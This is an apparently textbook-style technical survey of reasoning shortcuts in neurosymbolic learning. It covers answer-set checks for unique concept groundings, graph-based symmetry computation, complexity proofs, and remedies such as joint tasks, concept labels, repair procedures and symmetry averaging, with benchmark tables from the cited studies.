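The example also shows that a grounding can be ambiguous even when the rules link all the outputs to each other, as the two successor rules do for the three outputs. In MNIST-Half, by contrast, no rule links the digits 0 and 1 with the digits 2, 3 and 4, yet only one one-to-one grounding works. Takemura and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee uniqueness.

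### Searching for a second grounding

A complete check has to search all the groundings. Takemura and colleagues do this with answer set programming, in which a program describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List the outputs and the values, and give each output exactly one value. If you only want one-to-one groundings, also give each value exactly one output.
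2. Write each rule as a ban on the combinations that break it.
3. Confirm that the intended grounding satisfies all the rules.
4. Ban the intended grounding and search for another.

For the successor example, a program for the solver clingo can be this short:

```
value(0..2).  output(n0;n1;n2).
1 { takes(N,V) : value(V) } 1 :- output(N).
1 { takes(N,V) : output(N) } 1 :- value(V).
:- takes(n0,A), takes(n1,B), B != (A+1) \ 3.
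:- takes(n1,A), takes(n2,B), B != (A+1) \ 3.
:- takes(n0,0), takes(n1,1), takes(n2,2).
```

The second and third lines make the grounding one-to-one. A line beginning with `:-` bans whatever follows, and `\ 3` takes the remainder after division by 3. The last line bans only the complete intended grounding, because banning n0 = 0 alone would also remove any alternatives in which n0 = 0. The solver finds the two rotations.

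The search is exhaustive, so if it finds no alternative, the intended grounding is unique. Step 3 is necessary because contradictory rules have no solutions, so without it a mistake in the rules could look like proof of uniqueness. If the solver finds an alternative, the developer can add a rule that excludes it and run the check again.

### Results for eight benchmarks

Takemura and colleagues ran the check on eight rsbench tasks, with and without the requirement that each value appear exactly once. They set the solver to stop after 10,000 solutions:

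| Task | Outputs | Alternatives if values may repeat | Alternatives if each value appears once | Average time in seconds (may repeat / once) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 / 0.30 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 / 0.29 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
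| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 0.47 / 0.38 |

The intended grounding is unique for only two tasks, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, and only if each value must appear once. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to use every value, so developers should also run the version of the test that allows repeats.

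Where the table gives "at least 10,000", the solver reached its limit, so the true number of solutions is unknown and the time is how long the solver took to find the first 10,000. The limit doesn't affect the test for uniqueness, because one alternative is enough to show that a grounding isn't unique.

The last four rows also rest on very few examples. Takemura and colleagues encoded the arithmetic directly for the MNIST tasks, but for these four they represented the rule with synthetic examples: eight for each driving task, four for CLE4EVR and two for Kandinsky. More examples can only remove groundings, so a count of zero would carry over to the full training set, but a large count may not. The driving figures are lower bounds on the count for the eight examples, which is itself an upper bound on the count for the full data, so we can't tell from them how many groundings the full data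 allow.

To keep the search manageable, Takemura and colleagues reduced the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to 8, and from three pictures of three objects to two pictures of two. They call the resulting count, 3,455, a lower bound for the full task. But using only two examples may have raised the count, so it isn't a reliable bound in either direction.

In rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues use a program called countrss to count the candidate groundings that give every training example the right label. They represent each grounding as a matrix of 0s and 1s that maps true concept values to predicted ones, then write a logical formula that is true if the matrix labels every training example correctly. A program called a model counter counts the formula's solutions, or can estimate the number for larger tasks.

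For the rule "all three bits are 1", a single training example leaves 48 groundings if its label is 1 and 336 if its label is 0. For three-bit XOR, it leaves the 192 mentioned earlier. Each count is 48 times the number of bit combinations that have the example's label, which is 1, 7 and 4 respectively. An example therefore excludes more groundings when fewer combinations have its label.

Takemura and colleagues object that this method has to generate every combination of true concept values. That is feasible for MNIST-Half, which they say has 3,125 combinations, but the full Kandinsky task has 18 three-valued concepts and therefore about 387 million combinations.

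### Computing the symmetries with a graph

The answer-set check finds other groundings but doesn't determine whether a symmetry produces them. For that, you have to compute the symmetry group.

If there are few possible relabellings, you can try them all. Xu needed only 768 tests for the driving rule, because its three groups of concepts have only 256, 64 and 64 negation patterns, and each pattern is tested for two outcomes. But if two digits each have their own permutation, there are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, relabellings. For such cases, Xu represents the problem as a colored graph, a network of colored dots joined by lines, and analyzes it with the graph-automorphism solver nauty through its Python interface.

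One way to build such a graph for a label is:

1. Draw a dot for every value at every position, with a different color for each position.
2. Draw a dot in one more color for every solution.
3. Join each solution to the values it contains.

An automorphism of the graph is a rearrangement of the dots that preserves all colors and lines. Preserving colors means that it permutes the values at each position among themselves. Since it also preserves lines, applying these permutations to any solution gives another solution. The automorphisms are therefore exactly the label's per-position symmetries.

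When the product is 12, the solutions are (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2). The graph has 20 dots for values, four for solutions and eight lines. No two solutions share a value at the same position, so the solutions can trade places in 4! = 24 ways. At each position, six values appear in no solution and can trade places in 6! = 720 ways. This makes 24 × 720 × 720 = 12,441,600 symmetries. The solver can describe the whole group without listing them all, using a few permutations that generate the rest.

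You can adapt the graph to other scopes. If positions share a permutation, you can join the dots that stand for the same value at different positions, which forces them to move together.

Xu checked the graph method against a brute-force search on CLE4EVR and Kandinsky. Both methods found the same numbers of symmetries and sorted the solutions into the same orbits. The graph method has its own limit, however. It needs a complete list of solutions, and one label of the driving rule alone has 812,250 of them.

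### How hard the questions are in general

Complexity theory explains why no single method is likely to be fast for every rule set. These results apply to rules in a compact form, such as a formula or a program, rather than a complete list of solutions:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the intended grounding the only one? | coNP-complete |
| How many other groundings are there? | #P-complete |
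| Does the rule ignore a given input? | coNP-complete |
| Does a monotone rule have any symmetry? | coNP-complete |
| Does a rule have any symmetry? | At least as hard as coNP under randomized reductions, exact difficulty open |

Takemura and colleagues proved the first two results for one-to-one groundings, and Xu gives proofs of the others.

A question is in coNP if every "no" has a proof that is short and easy to check. For example, a second grounding proves that the first is not unique. A "yes" may have no short proof, because it means that no second grounding exists. "Complete" means that a fast method for this question would yield fast methods for every question in coNP, which is impossible unless P = NP. Counting the alternative groundings is at least as hard, because a count of zero means the grounding is unique. "#P-complete" means that this counting problem is as hard as counting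 the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

A single construction proves the first two results. It turns any logical formula into a set of rules whose alternative groundings are the formula's solutions:

1. Add a variable z to the formula and require z to be false. This doesn't change the number of solutions.
2. Give each variable two outputs and two values of its own, "true" and "false". A one-to-one grounding then has two options for each variable, which stand for making it true or false.
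3. Choose the intended grounding so that it makes every variable true. It makes z true, so it is not a solution of the formula.
4. Write rules that accept a grounding if it is the intended one or if it satisfies the formula.

The formula "x or y" gives three alternative groundings, one for each way to make the formula true. In general, the intended grounding is unique exactly when the formula can never be true. A fast test for uniqueness would therefore quickly detect any formula that can never be true, and a fast way to count alternatives would also count the solutions of any formula.

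Testing whether a rule ignores an input is coNP-complete. To prove hardness, take a formula F and a new input s, and consider the rule "s and F". The rule ignores s exactly when F can never be true, because s affects the answer whenever F is true. Xu shows that the problem remains coNP-complete even if you already know that every other input matters.

### Looking for any symmetry at all

The rule "s and F" doesn't show how hard it is to find out whether a rule has any symmetry, because F may have symmetries of its own. For example, if F is the parity of several bits, negating two of them is a symmetry, even though F is satisfiable and the rule depends on s.

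Xu avoids this by adding random parity conditions to F. If F can be true, the conditions may leave exactly one solution, and a rule with one solution has no negation symmetry except the identity. If F can never be true, it still has no solutions after the conditions are added, so every negation is a symmetry of "s and F". The chance of isolating one solution shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of variables, so enough repetitions make an error very unlikely. A fast test for symmetries would therefore give a fast randomized test for whether a formula can be true.

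The question may be harder still, because a yes answer requires some relabelling that preserves the label of every combination. Questions of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and coNP on its first level. For yes-or-no concepts, Xu proves that the question is not among the hardest on the second level unless the hierarchy collapses to its third level, a collapse that most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

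Monotone rules are easier to test, because their only negation symmetries involve inputs that the rule ignores. To show that a monotone rule has no negation symmetry, you need just one pair of combinations for each input that differ only in that input and give different answers.

Testing only small changes can miss a symmetry. Consider the rule "the third bit differs from both of the others", whose solutions are 001 and 110. Negating any one or two bits of a solution violates the rule, but negating all three gives the other solution, so it is a symmetry. For any odd number of bits, Xu constructs rules whose only nontrivial symmetry negates every bit.

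### Why the benchmarks take less than a second

These complexity results concern the worst case as rule sets grow, and the benchmarks are far from it. MNIST-EvenOdd has 10¹⁰ conceivable groundings if different digits may share a value, but a solver needs to try only 100 cases. The training sums relate the even digits to each other and the odd digits to each other, so choosing a value for one even digit and one odd digit determines the rest, which gives 10 × 10 combinations.

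The four MNIST tasks also took almost the same time. MNIST-XOR has only four conceivable groundings but took slightly longer than MNIST-EvenOdd, so most of the time is probably fixed overhead, such as starting the solver.

The driving tasks have more outputs, but they permit so many groundings that the solver finds alternatives almost immediately. The check is harder for large rule sets with many interlocking conditions and few or no alternative groundings, because the solver may have to rule out a vast number of candidates. None of the eight benchmarks is like this, so their run times don't indicate how long the check would take on such a rule set.

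The limit of exhaustive checks is easier to predict. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but fifty have about 10¹⁵.

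## Removing a symmetry with further rules, tasks or labels

Training can remove a symmetry only if it includes information that the relabelling would change. A second task, an extra rule or a few labelled concepts can supply this information. Some plausible additions have no effect, but you can usually work out in advance which ones will help.

### Training on two tasks at once

Suppose one network learns the concepts for two tasks, with rule sets b₁ and b₂. You can treat the two labels as a single label, (b₁(c), b₂(c)). A relabelling preserves this pair exactly when it preserves both labels, so the symmetries of the joint task are those the two tasks share. Marconato and colleagues proved more generally that a grounding, including one that merges values, fits the joint task exactly when it fits each task.

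With a shared digit reader and all 100 pairs of digits, labeling each pair with its absolute difference leaves one wrong reading, the reversal that turns each digit d into 9 − d. Adding the parity of the sum as a second label doesn't rule out the reversal, because it turns the sum d + e into 18 − (d + e), which has the same parity. The second label contains no new information, since the sum and the difference of two digits are always both even or both odd.

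Even a label that adds new information can fail to remove the symmetry. Suppose the second task asks whether the digits add up to 9. The difference doesn't determine the answer, since 4 and 5 add up to 9 but 3 and 4, which are also 1 apart, do not. The reversal changes the sum from d + e to 18 − (d + e), which equals 9 exactly when d + e does, so it is still a symmetry.

Adding the sum as a second task removes the reversal, because the reversal turns 4 + 1 = 5 into 5 + 8 = 13. The last digit of the sum is enough, although on its own it allows one wrong reading, which adds 5 to every digit and drops the tens. That reading turns a 4 and a 5 into a 9 and a 0, which changes their difference from 1 to 9. Each task allows only one wrong reading, and the two readings differ, so together the tasks fix every digit.

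For larger groups, all the symmetries need checking, because a new task can exclude a few that generate the rest and still leave others. If each of three bits has its own network, any two can be negated without changing the parity of all three. Adding a task that asks for the second bit excludes negating the first two bits or the last two, but it still allows negating the first and third, which is the result of applying both excluded symmetries.

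### Joint training in practice

The main experiment is on MNIST-AddMul, whose three training pairs leave the digits ambiguous for both sums and products. The one wrong reading that fits the sums turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1, so the products exclude it. Only the intended reading fits both. Marconato and colleagues trained ten networks with each method and got these average concept scores out of 100:

| Training labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
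|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The networks trained with the semantic loss had a label score of 99.5 on the sums but got essentially no digits right. A network that had learned the wrong reading would produce this result, because that reading gets all four digits wrong.

The choice of tasks matters most when the training set is small. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two pairs, a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, and recommend training on both the sum and the product. A network can still exchange 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both without changing any sum or product, so four readings remain, although the overview states that only the intended one does. A third label that records whether the first digit is larger would leave only the intended reading.

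There is little evidence beyond arithmetic. The overview lists joint training as untested on Kandinsky, CLEVR and BDD-OIA, and calls designing helpful tasks an open problem. It mentions the option of generating candidate tasks automatically and counting the shortcuts each one removes, but this could be very slow.

The overview also describes an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In a game by Umili and colleagues (2024), a player must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The network can therefore confuse the pickaxe with the gem and still play perfectly. The confusion becomes harmful when a later task needs only one of them. Training on such a task from the start would remove the symmetry.

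All this assumes fixed rules. If each task has its own learned rule layer, every layer can undo the same relabelling of the concepts, so even tasks with no common symmetry don't determine which name belongs to which concept. The overview reports that joint training helps such models but doesn't remove all their shortcuts.

### Adding a rule

Developers can also add a rule about the concepts themselves. For a task in which a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights never appear together. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights will then break the rule on any image of a pedestrian at a green light. This works only if the training set contains such scenes and the rule is true of them, which is doubtful for pictures with several traffic lights.

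The new rule excludes the swap, but a network can still report every pedestrian as a red light and omit any green light without breaking a rule.

For other tasks, there is no sensible rule to add. As the overview points out, you can't edit the rules of addition without changing what addition means.

### How many labels a symmetry requires

A labeled picture of a 3 rules out every symmetry that maps 3 to another value. The labels determine the grounding once only the identity leaves every labeled value unchanged. This assumes that the network already gives all pictures of the same digit the same value.

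A label for any one digit is enough to remove the reversal, because 9 − d never equals d for a whole number d. With the digits 0 to 8, the reversal would be 8 − d, and a label for 4 would not help because 4 maps to itself.

The parity of the sum requires eight labels if the grounding is one-to-one. Its symmetries permute the even digits among themselves and the odd digits among themselves, and can exchange the two classes. The network can swap any two even digits that have no label, so four of the five even digits need one, as do four of the five odd digits. Labeling all five even digits and three odd ones also takes eight labels but leaves two odd digits interchangeable.

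The question of whether two digits are equal requires nine labels, since any two unlabeled digits could trade places.

Without the one-to-one condition, parity requires all ten labels. After eight labels, the last even digit could still take any of the five even values and the last odd digit any of the five odd values, which leaves 25 readings.

One labeled example can fix several values. In CLE4EVR, the symmetries permute two colors, three shapes and two materials. If one network reads each attribute, a labeled red metal cube fixes both colors and both materials, but the other two shapes can still be swapped. A second labeled object with one of those shapes fixes them both.

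Networks that process the whole input at once require far more labels. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and colleagues show that if m combinations lead to an answer and v of them have labels, such a network can map the rest to any of the m combinations, in m^(m − v) ways. For the parity of three bits, four combinations lead to each answer, so all eight need a label. If each bit has its own network, a single fully labeled example is enough.

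### Bounds on the number of queries

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives general bounds on the number of queries needed to identify the intended grounding among N permitted one-to-one groundings. A query asks for the intended value of one network output. If there are r possible values, q answers can distinguish at most r^q groundings, so you need at least log N / log r queries, rounded up. Querying every output on which the permitted groundings disagree is always enough.

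The table compares these bounds with the exact numbers. The last row allows merged values, for which the same reasoning works:

| Rule, with a shared digit reader | Permitted groundings | Lower bound | Labels needed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Parity of the sum, one-to-one | 28,800 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Equality | 3,628,800 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Parity of the sum, values may merge | 19,531,250 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

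The lower bound is too optimistic for parity and equality because later answers carry less information. For equality, the first label has ten possible answers, the second nine, and the ninth only two.

The four-output example from Takemura and colleagues, with the rules n0 + n3 = 3 and n1 + n2 = 3, does reach the lower bound. One query has only four possible answers, so it can't distinguish the eight permitted groundings, but two queries can:

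1. Ask for n0. The answer is 0, so n3 must be 3. Only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3) remain.
2. Ask for n1. The answer is 1, which leaves only (0, 1, 2, 3).

Asking for n3 second would have been a waste, since n0 already determines it. Takemura and colleagues avoid this by choosing the output that takes the most distinct values across the remaining groundings. After the first query, n0 and n3 each have only one possible value, while n1 and n2 each have two.

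Asking for n1 first also leaves two groundings, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). The paper's introduction says fixing n1 = 1 leaves four, but its appendix correctly gives two.

The lower bound describes the worst case over all possible intended groundings. If one grounding has a value that no other shares, a single query that happens to reveal this value can identify that grounding among thousands. This can't happen when the permitted groundings form a single orbit of value permutations. The permutations then map any grounding to any other, so each requires equally many labels.

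### Repair one output at a time

Takemura and colleagues also describe a way to repair an ambiguous rule set automatically. It builds on their search for a second grounding:

1. Search for a permitted grounding other than the intended one. If there is none, stop.
2. Find an output where the two groundings differ.
3. Add a rule that fixes this output to its intended value, and start again.

Each round excludes at least the grounding it found and never excludes the intended one, so with k alternatives the procedure ends after adding at most k rules. The number of outputs is a tighter limit on the number of new rules, because an output that already has a fixed value can't differ again.

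Unlike ordinary domain knowledge, these rules need labelled examples. A rule that pictures of a 3 must get the value 3 can be used in training only if someone has identified some pictures of a 3, so the number of added rules is effectively a number of labels.

The procedure doesn't look for the smallest repair. Takemura and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard if you must choose from a given list of rules, each of which can fix several outputs. NP-hard means that a fast general method would also solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof uses the set cover problem, where you have to cover a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible:

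- Each item becomes an output, and there are no rules at first.
- Each set becomes a candidate rule that fixes the outputs for its items.
- An output that no chosen rule fixes can take a wrong value, so a repair must cover every output.

The smallest repair is then the smallest cover. This proof assumes that several outputs can share a value. If each value had to appear exactly once, fixing all outputs but one would be enough, and the correspondence between repairs and covers would no longer hold.

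Takemura and colleagues tested the procedure and a random variant on eight benchmarks, with values allowed to repeat and at most 100 rounds:

| Task | Outputs | Rules added, greedy | Rules added, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | Failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
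| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | Failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | Failed | Failed |

The results for MNIST-EvenOdd are easy to check by hand. One label for an even digit fixes all the even digits through the sums, and one label for an odd digit fixes all the odd ones. On BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, the procedure had to fix each output with its own label. The BDD-OIA traffic rules, as encoded for this test, did not reduce the number of labels needed.

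The failures are puzzling because the procedure as published should finish after at most 21 additions on SDD-OIA, which has 21 outputs, and after at most eight on CLE4EVR. Takemura and colleagues call the SDD-OIA result consistent with the NP-hardness of finding the smallest repair. But that hardness concerns only how few rules are enough, and fixing all 21 outputs is always a valid repair. Something in the code or the encoding probably differs from the published description.

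### Reconstructing the input

Labels cost money, so researchers have also tried to improve concepts without them, for instance by training a decoder to reconstruct each image from its concept. If the network classifies both 2s and 4s as 3, the decoder has no way to tell them apart, and the training loss rises.

However, the decoder doesn't detect a permutation, because it learns along with the rest of the system and nothing fixes which digit each input value stands for. If the network swaps 2s and 4s, the decoder can learn to draw a 2 when it receives the value 4, and a 4 when it receives a 2. In general, if a decoder D works for the intended concepts and a is a one-to-one relabelling, the decoder D′(c) = D(a⁻¹(c)) works equally well for the relabelled ones.

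Marconato and colleagues counted the groundings that remain for the parity of three bits when one network reads all the bits together. Perfect reconstruction reduces the 65,536 groundings that fit the labels to 4! × 4! = 576, because it only requires different inputs to get different concepts. These 576 are exactly the symmetries of the rule if a relabelling may rearrange whole combinations of bit values, so reconstruction doesn't remove any of the symmetries.

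In experiments, it often did not achieve even that. On MNIST-EvenOdd, only two of the 36 permitted readings are one-to-one. Marconato and colleagues tried combinations of three additions to the loss: reconstruction, some concept labels, and an entropy term that rewards the network for using all values about equally often. These are some of the average concept scores out of 100:

| Addition | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
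|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The guarantee for reconstruction assumes that the decoder gets the digit's identity only from the concept, but the decoder also receives information about handwriting style. If the digit's identity leaks into that information, merging two digits into one concept doesn't increase the reconstruction loss. The scores don't show whether this happened or training got stuck.

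The entropy term and labels complement each other. The entropy term discourages the network from merging digits, but it can't detect a permutation, because renaming the values doesn't change how evenly the network uses them. Labels can distinguish between the permutations that remain. The weak results for labels alone show that training with labels may still miss the intended grounding.

Contrastive learning has the same limitation as reconstruction. It trains a network to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images, and permuting the concept values preserves both properties. Any added loss term that doesn't depend on the names of the values leaves the symmetry in place.

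### Prototypes and pretrained models

The prototypes in *Right for the Right Reasons*, by Andolfi and Giunchiglia, do use the names. Each prototype is the average position of a few labeled examples in a space of image features, and the network classifies a new image by its distance to the prototypes. To swap 3s and 7s, the network would have to place most other 3s near the labeled 7s while keeping the labeled 3s away from the labeled 7s. A very flexible network could do this by memorizing the labeled examples.

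The method's guarantee assumes that case does not occur. According to Marconato and colleagues, if the concepts form separate clusters, one labeled example per concept value reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labeling everything. The assumption is plausible for digits but less so for traffic scenes, where a concept such as "the left lane is blocked" has no typical appearance. The overview lists both prototypes and ordinary concept labels as preventing all shortcuts on the arithmetic, Kandinsky and CLEVR tasks but not on BDD-OIA.

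Pretrained models could supply the labels without human labelers. A model trained on captioned images connects images to words, so developers can ask it whether a picture shows a pedestrian and use the answer as a label.

Such labels contain errors, and the overview cites recent findings that these models misidentify even some basic visual concepts. Random errors do little harm when the labels are only used to break a symmetry. For example, a modest number of images labeled with 60% accuracy is enough to tell whether a network has reversed its digits, provided that the mistakes are spread over the other digits. Systematic errors are more serious, because labels from a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights can't establish which is which, however many there are.

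### Spreading belief over the tied groundings

When no extra task, rule or label is available, the network's outputs can at least reflect uncertainty about which grounding is right. Ordinary training instead typically produces a network that uses one grounding with high confidence.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf propose a correction that needs no retraining. Take the trained network's probabilities p(c | x), relabel them with each of the symmetries g in the group G, and average the results:

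p̄(c | x) = (1 / |G|) Σ p(g⁻¹(c) | x), summed over every g in G.

Averaging over the symmetries leaves the label probabilities unchanged and spreads belief evenly within each orbit. The test used single digits from 0 to 5, where 1 and 2 share a label, as do 3, 4 and 5. After averaging, a network that had assigned nearly all its probability to 4 assigns about one third each to 3, 4 and 5. Its confident predictions of 0 stay confident because no symmetry changes 0.

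They measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. The table gives the error for the digits 1 to 5, averaged over repeated runs:

| Method | Label accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.996 | 0.588 |
| Averaging over the symmetries | 0.996 | 0.013 |
| Training toward an even belief | 0.995 | 0.054 |
| NeSyDM, trained ten times as long | 0.997 | 0.021 |
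| BEARS, five networks | 0.997 | 0.102 |

BEARS trains several networks to give different outputs, then averages those outputs. NeSyDM is a diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so it can represent dependencies between them. Neither method was given the symmetry group, whereas averaging over the group uses it directly, so the comparison mainly shows how much knowing the group helps.

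An even belief is harder to achieve when an input has several concepts. For XOR, a network that treats the bits as independent can't give both values of each bit equal probability and still predict the labels correctly. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained such a network toward the even belief, it gave every bit a probability of 0.5, and its label accuracy fell to 0.501, no better than chance. Its calibration error was only 0.016, close to the 0.013 from averaging, so calibration alone can't distinguish a network that has learned the task but is uncertain about the concepts from one that has learned nothing. Averaging avoids the problem because it starts with a network that has already solved the task and works on the joint probabilities of both bits.

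Averaging several independently trained networks is unreliable for XOR, because the averaged belief is split evenly between the two readings only if about half of the networks learned each one. The calibration error was 0.005 for one group of ten networks and 0.589 for another.

The averaging method also depends on having the right group. If the group is too small, the correction is safe but incomplete. Using only the exchange of 1 and 2 corrected the overconfidence for those digits but left it unchanged for 3, 4 and 5. If the group is too large, the method mixes concepts that the labels distinguish. Treating 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2 lowered label accuracy to 0.835, while the calibration error for the other digits stayed low. Developers should therefore check label accuracy to detect this mistake.

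For some tasks, averaging over the correct group changes nothing. In MNIST-Half, for example, the group contains only the identity, so a network that has merged 2 and 4 remains just as confident. An ensemble like BEARS could still reveal the problem if its members learned different groundings.

Large symmetry groups take a lot of computation. The equality rule has over three million symmetries, and Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's experiments sum over them one by one. For this rule, you could instead average within the two orbits, the 10 pairs of equal digits and the 90 pairs of different digits. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf haven't implemented such a method.

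Averaging can also hide distinctions that the network has learned. A network trained on the equality rule can separate 3s from 7s, even if it assigns them the wrong digits. After averaging, each individual image gets a probability of one tenth for every digit, so the output no longer distinguishes a 3 from a 7. It is therefore better to keep the original network and use the averaged output only as a measure of confidence.

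If labels become available later, the original network is also the one to correct. In the task with digits from 0 to 5, labeling a single 3 reduces the group from 12 symmetries to four, which can still exchange 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. Averaging the network over these four gives certain predictions for 0 and 3 and even splits between 1 and 2 and between 4 and 5. Marconato and colleagues describe how developers can use such uncertainty to decide what to label next. Here, one more label in each pair would remove the remaining ambiguity.
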